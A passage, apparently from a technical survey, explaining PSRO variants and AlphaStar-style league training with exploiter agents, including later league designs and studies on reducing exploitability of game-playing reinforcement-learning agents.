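$$\max_{\sigma\in\Delta(\Pi^{t})}\min_{\pi}u(\sigma,\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\sigma\in\Delta(\Pi^{t+1})}\min_{\pi}u(\sigma,\pi)$$

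and exploitability never rises from one iteration to the next. A developer can stop at any time without ending up worse off than at an earlier step.

This restricted game is too large to solve in the games where developers need PSRO. Anytime PSRO approximates the solution by using reinforcement learning to train an exploiter against the current mixture, while another algorithm shifts the mixture's weights away from policies that the exploiter beats. The exploiter then joins the population. McAleer and colleagues report much lower exploitability than ordinary PSRO in Leduc poker and in games with random payoffs. But the proof no longer applies, because the mixture won't shift away from a weakness that the exploiter misses. *Self-Play PSRO* extends this method by adding a second policy to the population in each iteration, the time-average of a strategy that trains alongside the best response.

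### Fewer games per response

Most of PSRO's computation goes into training the responses. Ordinary PSRO trains each player's response in separate games, so two players need twice as many games as one. Bighashdel and colleagues instead had all players follow the current meta-strategies, recorded one set of games, and trained every player's response on it.

The record covers only situations the current mixtures reach, so it may contain nothing about the moves a good exploiter would need. In Kuhn poker, which is small enough for the record to cover everything, the shared record worked nearly as well as separate training. In Leduc poker, progress stalled at a higher exploitability. Bighashdel and colleagues fixed most of this problem by having each player follow its unfinished best response with probability $\delta$ during data collection, which added examples of the play they wanted to improve.

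With this change, the method came close to ordinary PSRO in Leduc after 100 iterations, using 1 million training games instead of 2 million, at 10,000 games per response. Returning to separate training in every tenth iteration closed the remaining gap and raised the total to 1.1 million games. The method also performed comparably to PSRO in three simulated tasks with continuous movement, where Bighashdel and colleagues could only estimate exploitability. They estimated it by training three new opponents per player, each for twice as long as a response during PSRO, and keeping the strongest.

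Bighashdel and colleagues prove that if the learned responses are within $\epsilon$ of the best, the final mixtures are within $\epsilon+2R\delta$ of an equilibrium, where $R$ is the range of payoffs. The best results in Leduc came at $\delta=0.5$, where the bound is at least $R$ and so guarantees nothing. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

### Choosing opponents with information from outside the table

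Zhang and colleagues tried to supply the missing information by judging each new policy on what it adds to the population. They score a population by the exploitability of its best mixture. In each round, their method, Global PSRO, forms several meta-strategies, most of them at random, and trains a response to each. It then estimates the population's score with each response added and keeps the response that gives the lowest score. It also adds the exploiter trained during that estimate to the population.

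Training so many candidates separately would take too much computation, so one network represents all of them and takes the target mixture as an input. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid simultaneously for prizes. The largest test was Goofspiel with 13 cards, where each method had the same number of training steps. The table shows averages over four runs.

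| Method on 13-card Goofspiel | Estimated exploitability after 38.4 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.160 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with equilibrium weights | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.369 | 0.230 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.223 | 0.191 |

Global PSRO did better with a quarter of the steps than the other three did with all of them. Anytime PSRO was well ahead of ordinary PSRO early on but had lost its lead by the end, which fits its purpose of making it safer to stop training early. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO matched or slightly beat Global PSRO, presumably because the full game is so small that the restricted game soon resembles it.

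The Goofspiel figures come from trained exploiters because exact evaluation required too much computation. They also apply to the best mixture the evaluators could find over each population, which may differ from the meta-strategy a developer would have at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues did not count this final evaluation toward the training budget.

### Better rules for setting the weights

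Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, searched for better weighting rules without changing the responses. They gave a language model the code of a simple rule and had it write variants. An evolutionary search then kept the variants that produced low exploitability after 100 iterations on four small games, including two-player Leduc and four-card Goofspiel.

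The search produced a complicated rule, SHOR-PSRO. When Li and colleagues removed its parts one at a time, they found that several made little difference and some made results on new games slightly worse. They then wrote a much simpler rule, PM-PSRO. It repeatedly compares each policy's payoff with the population's average, adds up the differences and weights policies in proportion to their positive totals. The final meta-strategy is the average of these weights over all steps, and larger populations get more steps.

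Li and colleagues compared both rules with the standard ones on 18 games, the four from the search and 14 new ones. Both finished in the top three on every game and had the lowest exploitability on 12. On the new games, the simpler rule's exploitability was about 13% lower than the complicated one's (a difference of 0.059 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, averaged over the middle half of the results). Li and colleagues ran the search only once and did not prove that either rule converges.

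All of these tests used exact best responses, which limited them to games with fewer than 350,000 information sets. They therefore show how well the rules choose opponents when the oracle never fails. A developer of a larger game would have to test separately whether the advantage holds with learned responses.

Wang and colleagues improve how weights are set when a new policy joins the population. Many versions of PSRO adjust the weights gradually instead of solving each restricted game exactly. One of them, online double oracle, resets all the weights to be equal whenever the population grows. Virtual double oracle instead calculates the weight the new policy would have had if it had been there from the start. The calculation requires only the new policy's average payoff against the opponent's past play. If two existing policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new policy's calculated weight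 is 3, the new mixture gives them 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. A reset would have given each 1/3 and lost what training had established about the first two.

If the total penalty from insertions grows no faster than the population, exploitability after $T$ rounds with $k$ policies is at most of order $\sqrt{k/T}$. The known bound for online double oracle is $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$. The new bound covers only opponents already in the population, so it gives no guarantee against an exploiter from outside it. Wang and colleagues found that the calculated weights could concentrate too heavily on a few policies, and that discounting the history improved results in their experiments.

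### What the developer deploys

PSRO produces a mixture of policies, which a developer can deploy like the average in fictitious play, by drawing one stored policy before each game. The developer can leave out policies with zero weight, so in the game with gifts they would ship three of the four policies in the population. If one network represents the whole population, as in Global PSRO, the program can store that network and select a policy through its input.

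Drawing one policy from the mixture for a whole game can let an opponent work out which policy it is facing. Suppose a game consists of ten throws of rock-paper-scissors, and the mixture contains three equally likely policies that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. The opponent can only guess the first throw, but after seeing it can predict the other nine and win them all. The mixture therefore loses an average of 9 out of a possible 10 points per game, even though it plays each throw equally often across games.

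A training exploiter finds this weakness only if it can remember earlier throws. Without memory it breaks even, and PSRO stops with a mixture that seems unexploitable. Bighashdel and colleagues note in a footnote that, more generally, the identity of the drawn policy is a hidden variable for the player responding to it. They handle this by assuming that players remember the entire game.

The developer also has to draw a new policy as often as training assumed. If training treated every throw as a separate game but the deployed program draws one policy per customer, a returning customer gets the same advantage as the opponent in the ten-throw game.

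The developer can deploy a different mixture from the one used as the training opponent. Li and colleagues' search could use one rule for training and another for the final mixture, although a single rule did better in the simplified version. If training has to stop early, reweighting the finished population can help a great deal. In the game with A, B and C, moving from B alone to two thirds A and one third B cuts exploitability from 2 to 2/3 without training another policy to deploy. But finding those weights requires an exploiter that can play C, which is not yet in the population.

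## The AlphaStar league

PSRO trains an exploiter against a fixed mixture, adds it to the population and only then changes the mixture. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar's developers instead trained the exploiters and the policy under attack at the same time. They deployed a single network for each of the three races a player can choose, which is simpler than PSRO's mixture.

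### The first league and its show matches

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time for about ten minutes. Each sees only the parts of the map near its own units and has to send scouts to learn what the other is building. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. An agent has about 10^26 possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won.

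An early version of AlphaStar beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. According to Irpan's *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, each agent in that version's league had a slightly different reward, and some earned a bonus for exploiting particular other agents. DeepMind computed the equilibrium of the finished population, picked the five least exploitable agents and used a different one in each game. Some of Irpan's friends wanted one agent to play a professional many times, to see whether the professional could learn to exploit it. Irpan doubted that DeepMind would stop switching agents.

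MaNa won a live rematch in January 2019 against a prototype that had to view the map through a camera, as people do. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* attributes the win to the agent's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. MaNa kept landing small groups of troops from the air, and Irpan describes the agent wasting time marching its army back and forth across the map.

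DeepMind's next league started again from agents that only imitated people. It covered all three races and dedicated some agents to exploiting others. *AlphaStar* (2019) compares these exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing their flaws.

### Three roles

Every agent starts as a copy of a network trained on human games. A central program, the coordinator, arranges the matches and estimates how often each agent beats each of the others. It also saves frozen copies of the agents, which stay in the league as opponents. The three roles use the same learning algorithm but differ in the rules below.

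| Role | Opponents | When the coordinator saves a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen copies; 15% past main exploiters and older main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 × 10^9 steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some older copies of them while it is weak | When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 × 10^9 steps | After every copy |
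| League exploiter | All frozen copies | When it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 × 10^9 steps | With 25% probability after each copy |

The main agent's games against current main agents are ordinary self-play, and its games against frozen copies guard against forgetting. The last 15% target known weaknesses. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source reimplementation, first looks for a past main exploiter that still beats the main agent, then for an older main agent that the current one has trouble with. If it finds neither, it also uses these games for self-play, as AlphaStar did.

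After a reset, a main exploiter plays like the imitation network and loses almost every game to a strong main agent, which gives it little to learn from. While its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against older copies of the main agents, mostly ones near its own level. Resetting the exploiter each time a copy of it is saved makes it start from scratch, so it may find a different weakness.

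League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Such a strategy exposes a blind spot shared by the whole population, which training against that population could not have removed. The strategy may itself be easy to beat, but main exploiters don't target league exploiters, so nothing forces them to become sound all-round players. After the coordinator copies a league exploiter, the exploiter continues from the same point three times out of four and can build on what it has learned.

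Each agent's training hardware processed about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 × 10^9 steps take about 11 hours and 4 × 10^9 about 22. A main exploiter can therefore spend most of a day training against a main agent that is still learning. An attacker who trains against a released agent has an easier task because that agent is frozen.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Playing all frozen copies equally often would be fictitious self-play, and many of the games would be against opponents that the agent almost always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead used prioritized fictitious self-play. If agent $A$ can choose from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of frozen opponents, it meets opponent $B$ with probability

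$$\frac{f(P[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}}f(P[A\text{ beats }C])}$$

The function $f$ turns a win rate $x$ into a weight. The default is $f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^p$, which favours opponents that the agent loses to, and a larger $p$ strengthens this preference. Vinyals and colleagues do not give a value for $p$ in their description, and DI-engine uses $p=2$. The alternative is $f_{\text{var}}(x)=x(1-x)$, which is largest for opponents that the agent beats half the time.

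Suppose an agent has three possible opponents and beats them in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. The squared rule gives weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The alternative gives 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50. Dividing each weight by the total for its rule gives that opponent's share of the games.

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal weights | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
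|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Under the squared rule, an opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of zero, so the agent plays no games against it. That opponent stays in the league, and the coordinator keeps updating its estimates of the win rates. If the agent forgets how to beat an opponent, that opponent's weight rises again, however long ago it joined.

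A weak agent that concentrated on the hardest opponents would spend most of its time losing to agents far above its level. Main exploiters therefore use the weighting $x(1-x)$ when they play older copies of the main agents, and so do struggling main agents.

### Why the default approximates a worst-case objective

Fictitious play trains an agent to do well on average against past opponents. Vinyals and colleagues describe $f_{\text{hard}}$ as a smooth approximation of a different aim, doing as well as possible against the worst opponent. A short calculation shows the connection. Let $x_i$ be the agent's win rate against opponent $i$, ignore draws, and write $\nabla x_i$ for the change in parameters that raises this win rate fastest. If the agent meets each opponent in proportion to $(1-x_i)^p$, its average update points in the direction

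$$\sum_i(1-x_i)^p\,\nabla x_i=-\frac{1}{p+1}\,\nabla\sum_i(1-x_i)^{p+1}$$

Training therefore reduces the sum of the loss rates, each raised to the power $p+1$. With $p=0$ this is the plain sum, so the agent improves its average result, as in fictitious play. As $p$ grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum and the agent works almost entirely on its worst match-up. With squared weights ($p=2$), training reduces the sum of the cubed loss rates, which is between these two cases.

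This changes the outcome in the earlier example of an agent with 100 past opponents, one of which always beats it. If the agent wins 90% of its games against the other 99, equal weights give that opponent 1% of games, while squared weights give it half. Suppose learning to beat that opponent every time would lower the agent's win rate against the others to 88.9%. Its average loss rate would rise from 10.9% to 11.0%, so fictitious play would keep the weakness. Prioritized play would remove it, because the sum of cubed loss rates would fall from about 1.10 to 0.14.

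The worst case here is only the worst opponent in the league, so a strategy that no member has tried gets no weight, whatever the value of $p$. Prioritized sampling makes the main agent respond quickly to an exploit once a copy in the league uses it, but the exploiters have to find it first. Vinyals and colleagues do not prove that the process approaches an equilibrium.

### Human games as a source of strategies

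Agents rarely find new strategies in StarCraft through trial and error alone. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so it learns to go back to ground units. It would have to perform a long and precise sequence of actions by chance to discover that aircraft are worth building.

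Each AlphaStar network first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, all by people in the top 22%. Before any reinforcement learning, these networks outranked 84% of human players. League training then penalized agents when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. Main agents also received build orders from human games, each listing the first 20 buildings and units a player made, and were sometimes rewarded for following them. In ladder games against people, the agents chose their own openings.

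Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller-scale test of how much this mattered. They measured strength in Elo points against a fixed set of opponents, with an agent that never acts scoring 0.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
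| The same, with the penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders too | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent ended up weaker than the game's easiest built-in opponent, which scored 418. Starting from the imitation network added only 84 points to imitation alone, so most of the later gain came from keeping the agents close to human play during training.

The exploiters also depended on human data. They started from the imitation network, returned to it when reset and received the same penalty for diverging from it, so their attacks were probably variations on how people play. Training against them is useful preparation for human opponents, but it doesn't show how the main agents would fare against an automated attacker that isn't constrained to play like a person.

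### What the league cost

DeepMind trained twelve learning agents: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, which are chips designed for neural networks, for a total of about 16,900 chip-days. Each agent also had 16,000 games running at once on ordinary processors. By the end, the league contained almost 900 frozen copies, and DeepMind used around 130 million games between agents to analyse it.

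Nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, so three quarters of this hardware trained agents that DeepMind never meant to deploy. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the three roles add significantly to the cost of training. The training schedule is also a problem for a team with less hardware. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), a single exploiter period of the original length took more than ten days. The finished AlphaStar agent needed only one high-end consumer graphics card to run.

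### What the exploiters added

To test whether the exploiters were worth including, Vinyals and colleagues trained three smaller leagues, one with only main agents, one with main agents and main exploiters, and one with main agents and both kinds of exploiter.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
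| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The Elo column measures the agents a developer would deploy. The full league scores 284 points higher than main agents alone, which corresponds to winning about 67% of games by the formula Vinyals and colleagues give, or 76% by the approximation printed beside it.

Relative population performance compares whole leagues. Two leagues play a game in which each chooses a mixture over its own members, and the score is the first league's expected result when both mixtures are in equilibrium. A high score means that the first league can exploit the second without being very exploitable by it. The rise from 6% to 62% is large, but a league includes its exploiters. It can score well because it has a specialist to counter each opponent, while the single agent that the developer releases may not be able to counter them all. For a frozen main agent,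 the Elo gain is more relevant.

The experiment used a much simpler setup than the full league. All games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, and main agents split their games evenly between self-play and prioritized play. Training stopped after 10^10 steps, a little over two days at the full league's speed. The experiment therefore shows that exploiters help early in training, but not whether they still helped in the full league's sixth week.

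The choice of test opponents also favoured the leagues with exploiters. The opponents were 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, plus the first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters from the full league. A main agent that had trained with league exploiters had already practised against opponents of that kind. None of the test opponents had trained against the agent they were testing, so the ratings are weak evidence of how often a newly trained exploiter could beat that agent.

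Another experiment, without exploiters, shows that an average rating can be a poor measure of an agent's weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
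| Past versions by priority | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half by priority | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play came within 21 Elo points of the best method, but on average there was some past version that beat the self-play agent more often than not. A developer who looked only at Elo might miss this weakness and decide not to train against old opponents. Adding prioritized games removed the weakness without making the agent less strong. Playing only past versions prevented forgetting about as well but produced much weaker agents.

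### Signs of robustness during training

In the full league, main agents mostly improved without cycling. Newer ones consistently beat older ones, and the equilibrium mixture over all the frozen copies put most of its weight on recent ones. Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles of three agents in which each beats the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. This difference is too large to be explained by main agents being a minority of the league. If they made up a quarter of it and cycles were spread evenly over the roles, almost 50,000 would consist of main agents alone.

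These results describe AlphaStar's league more than StarCraft itself. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, which analysed the same table of results, points out that nearly every agent had trained to beat the earliest agents, which had never trained to defend themselves. As a result, the earliest agents look as weak as if they had been designed to lose. Cycles appeared in the data only as exploiters joined. The results also don't reveal strategies that no agent in the league found, just as games between only rock and paper players wouldn't reveal scissors.

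The main exploiters did worse against the league as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. As in PSRO, it could also mean that the exploiters were missing weaknesses that remained, as happened when a later team rebuilt the league.

A better check used the 17 human strategies, which the league never trained against. Vinyals and colleagues counted a strategy as beaten if the main agent won more than 80 of 160 games against it, and the share of beaten strategies rose steadily during training. This is evidence that the hardening carried over to opponents outside the league. But the agents playing these strategies were also frozen, so they could not adjust their attacks to exploit AlphaStar's responses.

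### Anonymous games against people

DeepMind then entered the agents on Battle.net, the game's official online ladder, which pairs players of similar strength. A monitoring program limited each agent to 22 actions in any five seconds, and the agents saw the map through a camera. All the human opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment, but they didn't know when they were playing AlphaStar. The games used the four maps that remained after a recent change to the official selection.

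The final Protoss, Terran and Zerg agents each played 30 games and won 25, 18 and 18 of them. Their ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 put all three in Grandmaster, the top division, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

Keeping the agents' identity secret was difficult. An earlier round of testing used agents from day 27 of training. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* recounts that after 50 games, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In replays they also saw actions that would be very hard for a person to perform. Vinyals and colleagues halted the test, although the agents' ratings were still rising. For the final agents, they spread the games over several accounts and calculated the ratings themselves with the ladder's statistical model.

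Secrecy made the test a fair measure of strength, but it also removed an attacker's advantage over a frozen policy, which is being able to identify the agent and play it repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". A ladder rating averages over the strategies people happen to use, whereas exploitability depends on the single best reply. If one opponent in a hundred used a strategy that beat the agent every time, a 30-game test would miss it about 74% of the time, and meeting it once would hardly change the rating. An attacker who knew the strategy could use it in every game. The agent would not learn from its losses, because its network receives the history of the current game but nothing from earlier ones.

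Experts who had watched AlphaStar suspected that such strategies existed. MaNa, whom DeepMind quotes in its announcement, said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that he thought it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

### The cannon rush

DeepMind published the replays of all the ladder games, and other researchers later found specific weaknesses in AlphaStar's play. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds gun turrets beside the opponent's base in the first minutes of the game. The attack often wins at once if the opponent notices it late, but it is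 risky because an opponent who notices early can stop it with a few workers, leaving the attacker behind.

Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to poor scouting. In the replays, AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was doing, which left it open to surprise attacks, especially in games between two Protoss players. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They don't say how many losses there were or which of the three tested versions suffered them. The final Protoss agent lost only three of its 14 games against other Protoss players, so if the losses were from that version, there can't have been many. They were also presenting a competing system with an added reward for scouting.

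Even a few losses to cannon rushes are informative, because DeepMind had included a cannon rush among the 17 strategies it held back for testing. An agent can beat one program's version of an attack and still lose to a person who places the cannons elsewhere or times them differently. The Grandmasters who won this way played AlphaStar in a test designed to keep it anonymous. Had they known which account was AlphaStar's, they could have played the same opening again.

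## Later league designs and stronger exploiters

The cannon-rush losses suggest that AlphaStar's exploiters either missed an attack that most experienced Protoss players know or never learned to execute it well. A league can only fix the weaknesses its exploiters find, so the teams that rebuilt AlphaStar's league mostly tried to improve the exploiters.

### How exploiters fail

The main agent learns little from an exploiter that can't beat it. Exploiters are more likely to fail in this way as training goes on, because the main agent keeps what it has learned while AlphaStar's main exploiters restart from the imitation network each time a copy of them is saved. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021), which trained a StarCraft II agent with far less computation than DeepMind used, found that exploiters took longer to train as the league grew larger and stronger. Huang and colleagues rebuilt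 AlphaStar's league and saw its exploiters gradually lose their advantage over the main agent.

Exploiters can also keep finding the same attack, because they earn reward for winning even when the league already contains the strategy they used. If they all start from the same network, they will tend to find whichever exploit is easiest to reach from there.

The third problem is the amount of compute required. A team with less hardware than DeepMind has to shorten the exploiters' training periods, which makes the exploiters even less likely to beat the main agent.

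### A league that collapsed to two attacks

*TStarBot-X* describes how a Tencent team rebuilt AlphaStar's league while generating training data at 1/73 of the original rate. The league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg on one map. In several repeated runs, the main agent settled within a few days on an early attack, either a rush with Zerglings (cheap, fast melee units) or a push with Roaches (sturdier ranged units). The other agents also used very few unit types.

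Tencent's exploiters fell further and further behind the main agent, which the team attributed partly to the imitation network they restarted from. AlphaStar's imitation network already played at the level of Diamond, an upper division of the ladder, so an exploiter that restarted from it could catch up with the main agent within one period. Tencent's network was smaller, had learned only from games between Zerg players and sometimes lost to people in Platinum, the division below.

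More hardware might not have fully solved the problem. AlphaStar's Zerg agent built only four types of combat unit, including Zerglings and Roaches, in its ladder games against other Zerg players.

The Tencent team first gave its exploiters different starting points. It trained six extra copies of the imitation network, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. An exploiter that starts from one of these copies already has a style that trial and error might never find.

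The team also let exploiters resume unfinished attacks. Its "adaptive evolutionary" exploiter looks for an earlier exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the current main agent, and continues from the one closest to 50%. If it finds none, it starts again from its original network. The team had tried always continuing from the most successful exploiter, but with short training periods this filled the league with strong versions of similar attacks and disrupted the main agent's training.

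Two more changes helped the main agent directly. Handwritten rules pushed it towards standard replies, such as preparing anti-aircraft defences after seeing enemy aircraft. In the last 15 of the 57 days of training, a penalty kept its first four minutes of play close to those of its previous copy, saved about 12 hours earlier.

In week-long comparisons, the more varied exploiters clearly improved the main agents, but the league as a whole became only slightly stronger. The handwritten rules made the final agent a little stronger and the penalty made it much stronger, so some of its strength did not come from better exploiters.

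Late versions of the agent won 24–0 against two Master players, neither of whom specialised in Zerg, and 11–1 against two Grandmasters. But on the last day of training, a few of the newest exploiters were still finding weaknesses in the main agent, winning about half their games or more against it.

### Starting exploiters from the main agent

Wang and colleagues tried to help exploiters keep up by starting each one as a copy of the current main agent, so that it already played well and only had to learn how to attack. To push each exploiter in a new direction, they rewarded it for following a particular human build order as well as for winning. The main agent won between 35% and 65% of games against its own unguided play, depending on the build order it followed, so a new exploiter given one of the best build orders started with an advantage.

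Wang and colleagues found build orders especially useful for training exploiters in the reaper rush, an early raid with fast infantry that human players often use. Exploiters rewarded only for winning had great difficulty discovering the rush and carrying it out well. With a build order to follow, they could specialise in it, and the main agent learned to defend against it, even when people played it. Wang and colleagues don't give win rates for this attack. Their agents also beat two top professionals 2–0 each, but a player has almost no time to find a weakness in two games.

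An exploiter that starts from another agent's policy may inherit its habits along with its skill. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, ran a form of PSRO on simulated football in which each new policy continued from the last one. In one run, where the population included the game's built-in opponent, the first policy beat that opponent by sending all its players forward. Every later policy kept this style with small improvements, such as more accurate shooting, so the population contained essentially one strategy. Replays show both teams standing in each other's penalty areas without defending.

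### Using the main agent's own estimates

Developers have an advantage over many attackers because they can look inside the main agent's network. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, used this to train exploiters with less data. An ordinary exploiter often has to finish a game before it gets any feedback, and then it learns only whether it won. But many main agents calculate an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how well they will do if they take action $a$ in situation $s$. In a zero-sum game, a bad position for the main agent is a good one for the exploiter, so these estimates can provide feedback after every move:

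$$r'=r-\alpha\gamma\max_a Q(s',a)$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is the situation the main agent faces after the exploiter's move, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards and $\alpha$ sets how much the estimate counts. When the game ends, only $r$ remains. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the exploiter can choose between two moves that lead to main agent estimates of 0.5 and −0.3. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma$ close to 1, the first move lowers the exploiter's reward by 0.05 and the second raises it by 0.03, so the exploiter can learn to prefer the second move long before it wins a game.

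Bairamian and colleagues also subtract a constant so that the extra term is never positive. Otherwise the exploiter could collect rewards by prolonging a good position instead of winning.

The main agent's estimates are likely to be least accurate where it is most exploitable. If it fails to recognise an attack, its estimate stays high until the attack has almost succeeded, which gives the exploiter misleading feedback. Bairamian and colleagues therefore keep $\alpha$ small. In Connect 4, where the opponent's evaluation was based on only three moves of lookahead, an exploiter that relied entirely on that evaluation lost most of its games. An exploiter that gave the evaluation a weight of 0.01 learned much faster than an ordinary one.

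Their largest experiment used For Honor, a sword-fighting video game made by Ubisoft, where some of the team worked. A game's rules can change every day during development, so training that takes weeks is useless. The league had one main agent and one main exploiter. The exploiter succeeded when it won 85% of its duels against a frozen copy of the main agent. In 100 hours, the new method produced 16 successful exploiters, compared with 13 for the ordinary method.

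Progress slowed greatly over time, judging by shorter runs in which the new method produced 11 successful exploiters in the first 24 hours. The slowdown may be partly due to waiting, because a successful exploiter can't start again until there is a new version of the main agent.

The main agent trained against these exploiters won 80% of 1,000 duels with the one trained against ordinary exploiters. A much simpler change, rewarding exploiters for every hit, produced a main agent that beat the ordinary one 76% of the time but won only 34% against the new method's agent. These figures compare the best of three runs for each method. They come from main agents playing one another, so they don't show how well a newly trained exploiter would do against any of them.

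### How much protection a larger population buys

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained a main agent against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting parameters, then froze the main agent and trained new exploiters against it. Each of the $n$ opponents trained for as many steps as the main agent, so this took $n+1$ times as much compute as training the main agent alone.

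One of their games was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Main agents trained for 25 million steps. Attackers took fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating agents trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to start beating agents trained against 80 opponents. Training against 80 opponents raised the developer's total training from 25 million steps to about 2 billion, but raised the attacker's by at most about 15 million.

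Each increase in population size helped less than the one before. Attackers that kept training eventually beat even the hardened agents on average. The results varied a lot between runs, and some self-play agents resisted attack without any hardening.

Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation is often acceptable because developers usually have more computing power than attackers and may be able to limit how many games an attacker can play. However, these limits work only while the attacker has no copy of the policy, and a successful attacker can share the exploit with others.

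In the second game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the main agent has to work it out by watching that player. A population of two protected the main agent about as well as a population of 16. Attackers needed at least as many training steps as the main agent had received before they could outperform its training opponents, and even with twice as many steps they gained little.

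Czempin and Gleave think two opponents were enough because the game has only a few broad strategies. If so, the population size a developer needs depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows, and nobody knows that number for a game like StarCraft.

Simple Push also shows how an irrelevant input can create a weakness. Attackers could not beat self-play agents until Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other one of 50 meaningless signals. A perfect player would ignore the signals, but the attackers learned to use them to confuse the trained agents.

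Czempin and Gleave suggest that fewer opponents might be enough if training made them differ from one another. Global PSRO partly does this, because it selects policies in a way that makes a repeated attack unlikely to join the population. But a StarCraft league would have to make the same estimates with games that take much more compute.

### ROA-Star's guided exploiters

Huang and colleagues built Tencent's ROA-Star, which uses human build orders to make exploiters stronger and more varied. They took 193 build orders from about 121,000 human games between Protoss players. As in AlphaStar, the main agent practises following them. For each build order, the league keeps a running record of how often the main agent wins with it and how far the agent's actual buildings and units differ from those listed. Both figures are needed because a build order with a low win rate may be a good plan that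 the agent hasn't learned to carry out.

Whenever an exploiter resets, the league chooses one of three types at random:

| Type of exploiter | Build order it follows | Starting network | Share of resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most | Current main agent | 30% |
| Explorative | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately | Imitation network | 50% |
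| Unguided, as in AlphaStar | None | Imitation network | 20% |

A guided exploiter keeps the same build order until its next reset. An exploitative one can therefore spend its whole training period improving its unit control with a build order that already works. An explorative one tests a build order that the main agent has rarely used and that the league may be unable to counter.

ROA-Star trains its explorative exploiters with a different build-order reward from the one AlphaStar used for its main agents. AlphaStar rewarded overall similarity between the planned and actual build orders, so an exploiter could get most of the reward by making the common units and leaving out the crucial ones. ROA-Star rewards each correct item only until the first mistake, and also trains the exploiter directly to make the item it missed.

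Huang and colleagues tested this on six rarely used build orders. After 400 million steps, exploiters that had correctly followed a build order up to its last item also made that item correctly 50% to 80% of the time, while those trained with AlphaStar's reward never did.

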